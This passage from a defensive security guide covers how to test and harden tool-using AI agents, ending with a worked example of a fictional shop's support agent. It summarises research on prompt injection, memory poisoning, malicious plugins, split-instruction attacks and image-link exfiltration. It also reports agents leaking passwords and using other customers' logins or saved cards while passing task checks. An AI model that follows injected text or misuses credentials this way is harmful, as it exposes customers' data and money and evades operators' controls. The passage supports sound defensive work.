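| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Mean | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

SeClaw's defences helped the two GPT models a great deal and the others hardly at all. Opus 4.6's total stayed nearly constant, but attacks through malicious add-ons fell from 54.0% on OpenClaw to 18.0% on SeClaw, while attacks on stored memory and settings rose from 10.0% to 31.7%.

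Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on SeClaw than on OpenClaw against attacks on stored memory and settings, whose success rate rose from 53.3% to 61.7%, and against prompt injections, whose success rate rose from 58.0% to 71.0%. Niu and colleagues trace this to SeClaw's structured tools, such as the one for notifications. On OpenClaw, Gemini wrote notifications as free text and left passwords out. SeClaw's tool has a required field for the message body, and Gemini filled it with the real password. An operator who tested only the old free-text channel would have missed this leak and recorded an improvement.

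Some of SeClaw's defences made almost no difference to the attacks they were meant to stop. Its memory checks and rollback, for example, lowered the success rate of memory attacks by about one percentage point. Malicious plugins always succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because their code runs inside the gateway and never passes through the model. SeClaw blocked them every time by refusing to load plugins that come bundled with skills, so users lose access to those plugins.

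### Should safety depend on the settings?

Pirch and colleagues tested mostly default settings because typical users keep them. Stricter settings would have done better, but choosing them takes expert knowledge, and they argue that a product should be reasonably safe without it. OpenClaw's developers say its defaults are already reasonably safe. For example, on most chat channels, OpenClaw sends an unknown sender a pairing code and doesn't process the message until the owner approves.

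Both positions are defensible for different users. Pairing keeps strangers out, and the eleven attacks by someone with permission to message the agent matter little to a person who is its only user. But pairing doesn't stop the five attacks that came through a skill, or make untrusted web pages and emails safe to read. Sandboxing by default would protect more people, though it would also break tasks that need the user's own files and programs, and those tasks are much of the reason for running such an agent at home.

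Regardless of who should have chosen the safe value, the operator has to find out which value is in force and whether it works. The sixteen attacks are an incomplete starting point for this. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) uses 205 test cases in 13 categories, including spread from one machine to others on the network, which the sixteen attacks don't cover.

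### Acceptance tests for a setting

An acceptance test determines whether a control is ready for use. The method of Pirch and colleagues, with a few additions, provides a test sequence that works for most settings. The tests run on a copy of the agent with fake data, which is reset before each run.

1. Attempt the action with the setting off. If it fails anyway, a later failure won't show that the setting works. When Narisetty and colleagues looked into why no attack succeeded on their office tasks, they found that the agent could achieve only three of the six attack goals even when asked directly.
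2. Turn the setting on and attempt the action directly. The best way is to send the forbidden tool call straight to the runtime, so that the model can't refuse it first. Where the product doesn't allow that, use the most obedient model available.
3. Attempt the same result through every other channel in the inventory: the shell, a script, a timed job, a second agent, an outside service.
4. Restart the agent and repeat. Do the same after each update.
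5. Run the agent's ordinary tasks and count how many it still completes.

Evidence for each step should come from outside the agent, for example from a file's contents, a mail server's log or an operating system record. To detect leaks, a tester can plant fake credentials containing unique strings and search for those strings afterwards. Niu and colleagues did this across nine output channels, including the agent's replies, its memory and the gateway's log. The log needs checking because an agent may keep a password out of its reply and still write it to disk. A search for exact strings will miss a copy the agent has encoded, so a tester should also look for unexplained outgoing data.

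A restart can change a test's result in either direction. A test run in an old OpenClaw sandbox may not reflect a recent change to the settings. OpenClaw provides a command that deletes existing sandboxes so that the next ones use the current settings. An attack can also outlast a restart. Niu and colleagues tested for this by planting an instruction in memory, restarting the gateway and holding an ordinary conversation to see whether the instruction still had an effect.

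### Acceptance tests for a redesign

Whoever tests a redesign needs to know how it works, because adaptive attackers found filter weaknesses that fixed attacks had missed. Cheng and Tsao's test of a reader and an actor also lacked an adaptive attacker. Narisetty and colleagues propose a tester who knows the policy and tries rewording attacks until they get through, forging the source of data, persuading the person who approves exceptions, and looking for side channels.

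They would report the number of approval requests and the added running cost, along with attack success and completed tasks. The approval count is easy to overlook, but a redesign that requires the user's approval forty times a day will soon cause approval fatigue.

Labels need their own test. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail where data first gets its label, and found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. A tester can put a harmless marked sentence into each input channel, such as an email body, an attachment, a web page, a memory file, another agent's messages and text the user pastes, and check its label just before a tool call. The tester should repeat the check after each step that transforms the text. This could have caught the bug in CaMeL that dropped a label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value.

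To look for side channels in a design like CaMeL, the tester can keep the program fixed, change one secret and compare what an outsider can observe. If obs(s) is everything visible outside when the secret is s, including messages, web requests, errors and timing, then a design with no leak should satisfy

obs(s) = obs(s′) for every pair of secrets s and s′,

apart from ordinary variation in timing. One clear difference proves a leak. Finding none covers only the pairs the tester tried, so it makes sense to pick pairs on either side of a condition in the program, such as balances just above and just below a limit.

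### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the gap that develops over time between the settings an operator tested and the settings in use. Because of it, a control that passed a test in March may fail in June even though nobody decided to weaken it.

According to OSV, OpenClaw version 2026.2.15 added a setting for which sessions an agent's session tools can reach, and by default limited them to the current session and the sessions it had started. OpenClaw's current documentation lists the default as every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. An operator who tested the narrower default in February but never set it explicitly could have lost that limit in an update.

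Deleting agents can also disable an allowlist. OpenClaw lets an operator list the agents that may contact one another, but it treats an empty list as no restriction. Deleting an agent removes its name from the list, so deleting the last listed agent lets all the remaining agents contact one another.

OpenClaw's *Security* recommends running its audit command after any configuration change. The audit can find, for instance, that the sandbox is configured but turned off, or that a rule for one agent overrides a stricter rule for all agents. It is easy to run daily, but it only reads settings and doesn't attempt the forbidden actions. It also reports the wide session access only as information unless it finds signs that the users don't trust each other.

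Setting every important value explicitly, even one that matches the default, prevents some drift. When Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans from 14 August, users who had chosen a mode themselves kept it unless they accepted a prompt to switch. Defaults managed by an organisation did not change.

### When to sort again

Drift calls for repeating a test, but some changes can alter which kind of control a risk needs. Five events should send the operator back to the inventory and the five questions:

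- **A new tool.** It may offer a way around an existing check. OpenClaw-style agents can install skills themselves, so the operator may have to compare the installed tools with the inventory on a schedule.
- **A new data source.** Text from it may reach tools that only trusted text could reach before. In versions of Claude Code that support it, sessions can send each other messages with nothing to enable, according to Anthropic, so one session may now read text that another wrote after opening an untrusted file.
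- **A new credential.** The same tool call can now do more. Hardy's compiler became unsafe when somebody gave it one more permission.
- **A new model.** Its refusals may have been hiding a missing control, and a replacement may refuse less. It may also handle a tool's required fields less carefully, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on SeClaw.
- **A new default.** It can change any value the operator never set.

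The operator doesn't have to redo the whole analysis after every change. A new tool or data source adds paths, and the operator needs to ask all five questions about each one. A new credential affects only the paths that use it, though it may make a tolerable risk intolerable. A new model doesn't change the strength of a deterministic check, so the operator can concentrate on how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and on the paths where they accepted the risk partly because of the previous model's cautious behavior.

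## A worked example: a customer-support agent with eight risks

A fictional online shop sells kitchen appliances and uses an agent to answer support tickets. Its prices, ticket volumes and staff costs are also invented, but the attack success rates and token costs come from published tests. Each month, the agent handles about 4,000 tickets and its model bill is $500. Anyone can file a ticket through a web form, with or without signing in.

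### The agent as installed

| Tool | What the model fills in | Credential | Initial setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Ticket number | Help-desk token for all tickets | Tickets from anyone |
| Look up account | Customer's name or number | Shared database login | Any customer |
| Query database | SQL text | The same shared login | Read and write |
| Issue refund | Order number and amount | Payment-service key | No limit |
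| Send email | Recipient, subject and body | Support mailbox | Any recipient |
| Save and read notes | Free text | Agent's system account | One file for all customers |
| Write file | File name and contents | Agent's system account | Working folder, which also holds the agent's settings |

The runtime loads the database login at start-up and uses it for every ticket. The payment service returns money only to the card that paid for the order. Nobody has set a spending limit with the model provider.

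This agent reads text from strangers, can access private records, and can send money and mail. It therefore has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and we need to ask the five questions about each of its risks.

### The eight answers

The answers below are for the best setting available against each risk. A dash means an earlier "no" ruled the setting out.

| Risk | Can something refuse? | Enough information? | Task still possible? | Setting out of reach? | Remaining risk tolerable? | Result |
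|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $200 | Yes, the payment service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Setting |
| Database write | Yes, the database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Setting |
| Runaway cost | Yes, the model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Setting |
| Edit to its own settings | Yes, the operating system | Yes | Yes | Only after the file moves | Yes | Setting |
| Account data mailed to a stranger | Yes, the mail tool | Only with a fixed recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Setting |
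| Small refund triggered by ticket text | Yes, the payment service | No | – | – | – | Redesign |
| Lookup of another customer | Yes, the database | No | – | – | – | Redesign |
| Memory carried between customers | No | – | – | – | – | Redesign |

### Refunds, writes, costs and the settings file

The operator sets the payment service to refuse any refund above $200, and staff handle larger ones. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a similar rule in Cedar, a language for access policies. The rule is meant to let only a user named John issue refunds, and only of $500 or less. But as written, it requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The error does little harm, but it shows why a tester should try the limit itself as well as values on either side.

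Cedar evaluates each refund request using only that request's details, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds per day. The shop sets this limit at $1,000, which leaves room for its genuine refunds of about $600 a day. Neither limit stops the agent from falsely promising a customer $900 by email, so staff may have to correct such a promise.

A read-only login prevents the agent from writing to the database. The agent doesn't need write access, because the help desk records closed tickets and the payment service records refunds.

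To control runaway costs, the operator limits the agent to 20 steps per ticket and $750 a month. An attacker could still use up the monthly budget by filing thousands of long tickets. Having staff answer tickets until the operator raised the budget would be annoying but tolerable.

The step limit is in a settings file that the agent can rewrite, the same weakness as in Amp. The operator moves the file to a folder that the agent's system account can read but not change. This follows the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance to developers to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

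### Email with a fixed recipient

The operator turns on an option in the mail tool that ignores the recipient the model supplies and uses the address on the account of the customer who signed in to file the ticket. If nobody signed in, the tool sends nothing and the ticket goes to staff. A list of permitted domains would not work here, because customers and attackers use the same public mail providers.

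This setting suits an agent that writes only to customers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested a support task that also involved coordinating with outside suppliers. A fixed recipient would make that task impossible. The developer could add a second mail tool that sends only an order number to one supplier's address, but that would be a redesign.

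The agent must also be unable to change the stored address. With the original database login, hidden text could have led the agent to replace a customer's address with the attacker's and then send mail to it. The read-only login prevents that.

An email to the right person can still leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe injections that put a customer's data into a link the customer may click, or into the address of an image that loads automatically. Clicking the link or loading the image sends the data to the attacker's server. The operator therefore sets the mail tool to send plain text and remove links to other sites.

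### Why small refunds need a redesign

Suppose one customer writes that a $60 blender arrived broken. Another, whose blender works, writes that a new policy requires the agent to refund every order from March. As with the two payments to the builder, the payment service receives the same request both times, so any refund limit that allows the first also allows the second.

The attacker here is the customer, because the money can only go back to the card used for the purchase. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested 100 such messages on five models across ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective technique was to split an instruction into harmless-looking parts and get the model to combine them. A filter that reads one sentence at a time would probably miss this. Zhang scored only the model's first reply and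 gave it no tools, so a successful attack produced a promised concession, not a payment.

A support agent needs a source of trusted values other than the user's request. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes an agent that may send money only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, but the design assumes an honest user. In a support agent, the request is the ticket, and a dishonest customer can state any amount in it.

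The shop's redesign therefore takes the amount from the order record. A reader model with no tools turns the ticket into an order number and one of four reasons, such as "arrived broken". Ordinary code then checks that the signed-in customer placed the order, that it arrived within the last 30 days and that nobody has refunded it. If all three hold, the code refunds the price in the record. The ticket can no longer change the rules or the amount. A customer can still falsely claim that a blender arrived broken, as they could with a human agent.

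### Lookups through one shared credential

Under the shared login, the database has no information about which customer a query is for. No setting can fix this, because the runtime can hold only one database credential.

The developer has to replace the login with a delegated credential, a token for the signed-in customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction for customer-service chatbots, so that the model cannot access another user's data during a session. A person who hasn't signed in gets no token, so the agent can answer only general questions for them.

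The token doesn't stop the agent from sending a customer more of their own data than the reply requires. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes found problems of this kind when they gave three agents twelve ordinary office and service tasks, including refunds and order tracking, with no attacker (Baek et al.). No agent was fully correct and safe across all twelve, and the agents mishandled data in many of the tasks they completed.

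### Memory carried between customers

The notes file fails at the first question because the runtime copies the whole file into the context when the agent opens it, and no component can withhold one customer's notes.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when users share an agent's memory store. They filled one store with 763 logins from 99 simulated users and, for each task, gave the agent the five most relevant notes from it. Those notes included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks needed. Only partitioning the store by user removed this exposure.

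The agents rarely used a stranger's login when they found one this way. But So and colleagues also ran a stress test in which the memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's record. Seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. A support agent could face a similar situation whenever a first-time customer writes in, because the file contains other people's details and none of the customer's.

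Writing the owner's name into each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. The shop could do this quickly, but it remains a model-level control because the agent still reads the other customer's note. Much of the misuse also returned when the recorded owner was wrong.

Shared notes can carry attacks as well as private data. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested attacks in which someone plants text in one interaction and a later, unrelated request activates it. Agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction were still vulnerable to these delayed attacks.

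Memory risks sometimes need only a configuration change. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering notes by owner, or checking each note's owner before the model sees it, also blocked leaks between users. If the shop had bought a memory service with such a filter, the developer could turn it on in the settings. But the shop's notes have no owner field, so the developer has to build separate storage for each customer.

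### A leak that looks closed

The shop's team could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the read-only login. For example, they might record "ticket text leaks the customer database" as a single risk and mark it closed once the login is read-only.

A test based on a published attack would seem to confirm this. In 2025 a team at General Analysis planted instructions in a support ticket in a Supabase database. When a developer used the code editor Cursor to read the tickets, Cursor's agent could follow the instructions, read private data and write it back into the ticket for the attacker to see. Willison (2025) noted that the agent's credential bypassed the database's rules about who may read which rows. If the shop's team repeated this with a read-only login, the attack would fail at the last step because the agent couldn't write to the ticket.

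The agent could still read every customer's record and send email. Restricting email to the verified account holder wouldn't prevent a leak, because an attacker could sign in with their own account and receive the email. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode. Supabase had no reports of a customer losing data this way, but it recommends connecting agents only to test data. The shop can't follow that advice because a support agent needs access to real accounts.

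The mistake would show up in the database log. An ordinary ticket concerns one customer, so its queries should return only one customer's rows. If the log shows rows from two customers for one ticket, the agent can read too much, even if no data has left the company. An automatic daily count of customers per ticket would detect this without anyone guessing the attacker's method.

### What the attacks would cost

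The sorting shows that three risks need a redesign, but not whether the redesign is worth its price. If attackers send n hostile tickets a month, each succeeds with probability p, and each success costs L, then

expected monthly loss = n × p × L.

Suppose the shop gets 50 hostile tickets a month. It can set p to the 2.83% that Cheng and Tsao measured for hostile emails against a single agent. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.0283, or about 1.4 a month. For the split into a reader and an actor, the shop can use their finding that 2 of 649 previously successful attacks still worked. It can estimate the extra running cost from CaMeL, which used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. At that ratio, the $500 model bill would rise by $900 to $1,400.

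| Per month | Refunds at $200 each | Leaks at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with one agent | $283 | $70,750 |
| Expected loss after separation | $1 | $218 |
| Extra model cost | $900 | $900 |
| Net result of separation | Loses $618 | Saves $69,632 |

Separation costs the same and blocks the same share of attacks in both columns, but the answer differs because a leak costs 250 times as much as a refund. If refunds were the shop's only problem, it would do better to keep the $200 limit and accept a loss of about $283 a month. Since the shop needs the redesign anyway because of the leaks, it can also reduce the refund risk at little extra running cost.

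Separation is worth its cost when n × p × L × (1 − s) exceeds that cost, where s is the share of successful attacks that still work after separation. The attack success rate must be above 9.0% for refunds and above 0.036% for leaks.

A setting can also limit the refund loss. If fifty successful tickets arrived on the same day, the daily limit on total refunds would hold the loss to $1,000. No comparable limit exists for a leak, because a single email can contain thousands of records.

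The leak figure is useful for comparing options but isn't a forecast, since a real shop would switch the agent off after the first leak. A more practical number is the chance of at least one success in a month, which is 1 − 0.9717^50, or about 76%, if the tickets are independent. After separation, the shop could expect one success about every 19 years.

These figures combine tests of different systems. Cheng and Tsao did not measure the running cost of their split, which may be lower than CaMeL's. Xu and colleagues compared five defences on 15 open models, most of them small, and found that token use varied widely. Their own defence, CapLite, used 0.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and CaMeL used 3.3 times as many. At those rates, the shop's bill would be about $305 with CapLite or $1,673 with CaMeL.

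Tickets that the redesigned agent can't finish could cost more than the extra tokens. Each percentage point of unfinished tickets sends 40 a month to staff, which costs $100 at five minutes per ticket and $30 an hour. In tests by Xu and colleagues, agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. A similar drop of 21 points would cost the shop $2,100 a month, more than twice the $900 for extra tokens. Separation would still be worthwhile for leaks, but it would be even less worthwhile for refunds.

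The shop must also pay to build the new system. If that costs $30,000, preventing leaks would recover the cost in about two weeks, ignoring any lost functionality. Preventing refunds alone would never recover it at the original success rate.

### If attackers adapt

The 2.83% comes from ready-made attacks, so the shop should repeat the calculation with a higher success rate. A tenfold increase is plausible. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, simple attacks got past the PromptArmor filter 8.0% of the time. The total rose to 75.5% after the attackers had also tried more deceptive texts and adapted them to the defence. In the same study, data-stealing attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 56% of the time in a test built around realistic service conversations.

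With a tenfold increase, p is 28.3% and the shop can expect about 14 successful attacks a month. Attackers may also get better at defeating the separation, so the last two rows of this table assume that 20 of 649 successful attacks get past it instead of 2.

| Per month, with p at 28.3% | Refunds | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with one agent | $2,830 | $707,500 |
| After separation, if 2 in 649 survive | $9 | $2,180 |
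| After separation, if 20 in 649 survive | $87 | $21,803 |
| Net saving, if 20 in 649 survive | $1,843 | $684,797 |

Separation now pays for itself even for refunds, although recovering the $30,000 would take about 16 months. The decision for leaks doesn't change, but the remaining loss rises from $218 to $21,803 a month, which a shop might no longer accept. It could then limit what one successful attempt can expose, for example by hiding payment details and old addresses from the agent.

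The result could be even worse than tenfold. Cheng and Tsao's 2.83% is the share of different texts that worked. An attacker who finds one of those texts can send it fifty times, and most of the copies may succeed.

### Settings for the first day

On the first day, the operator applies the settings for the first five risks:

- a $200 limit on each refund and $1,000 on each day's total
- a read-only database login
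- a limit of 20 steps per ticket and $750 a month
- a settings file that the agent cannot write to
- plain-text email to the signed-in customer only

The other three risks need restrictions until the redesign is ready. The operator turns off the notes file, account lookups and database queries, so the agent can answer only general questions and staff handle the rest. Staff also check every refund against the order record before approving it.

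These restrictions are expensive. If half of the tickets need a lookup and each lookup takes two minutes, staff spend about 67 hours a month on them, which costs $2,000. Approving 300 refunds at a minute each costs another $150. To cover that $150, the approvers would have to prevent about 53% of the expected $283 in refund losses. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The shop's staff may do better, because they review only about ten refunds a day and can check each one against the order record.

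### The redesign and its tests

The developer should build the customer tokens first, because they prevent the most expensive losses and save the most staff time. Next come separate notes for each customer, then the reader model and the refund code. The shop marks a risk as resolved only after its test passes on a copy of the system with fake customers.

| Risk | Test that closes it |
|---|---|
| Refund above $200 | Request $199, $200 and $201 directly from the payment service; only the last fails. On a fresh day, request six refunds of $200; the sixth fails. |
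| Database write | Try to add, change and delete a row with the agent's login; the database refuses all three. |
| Runaway cost | Force a loop; the runtime stops at step 20. Lower the monthly cap to $1; the provider stops the agent. |
| Edit to its own settings | Try to change the file with every tool the agent has; the contents stay the same. |
| Account data mailed to a stranger | Give the mail tool an outside address and an image link; the mail server's log shows only the customer's address and plain text. |
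| Small refund triggered by ticket text | Let testers who know the design write tickets; no refund goes out unless the order meets all three conditions. |
| Lookup of another customer | Ask for customer B's record with customer A's token; the database returns nothing. |
| Memory carried between customers | Save a marked sentence for A, then search for it and request it by record number in B's session; neither returns it. |

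The memory test uses two routes because a fault may affect only one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that correctly identified which agent was calling but didn't use that identity when fetching a record by its number, so an agent could read a record belonging to another group. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and 36 repeated attempts to read another group's record all failed.

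The tester should also check the logs for ordinary tickets, even when the agent appears to have succeeded. So and colleagues found 29 runs in which an agent passed the task's official test while using another person's account. In one, the agent bought the right earbuds with somebody else's saved card.

### Which settings to lift

Once the token test succeeds, the operator can turn account lookups back on. Database queries should stay off unless staff can name a kind of ticket that needs them. After the memory test, the operator can turn the notes back on with empty storage, because the old file may contain planted instructions or details from several customers.

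Refund approval can end in stages, in line with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to expand an agent's autonomy gradually. For the first month, the new code might refund up to $50 without approval, and then up to $200 if the logs contain no unexplained refunds. If they contain any, every refund needs approval again.

The refund limits, read-only login, protected settings file and fixed recipient all stay. The spending cap stays too, but the operator has to raise it before the redesign goes live. At $1,400 a month, the agent would reach the old $750 cap after about 16 days and stop answering tickets.
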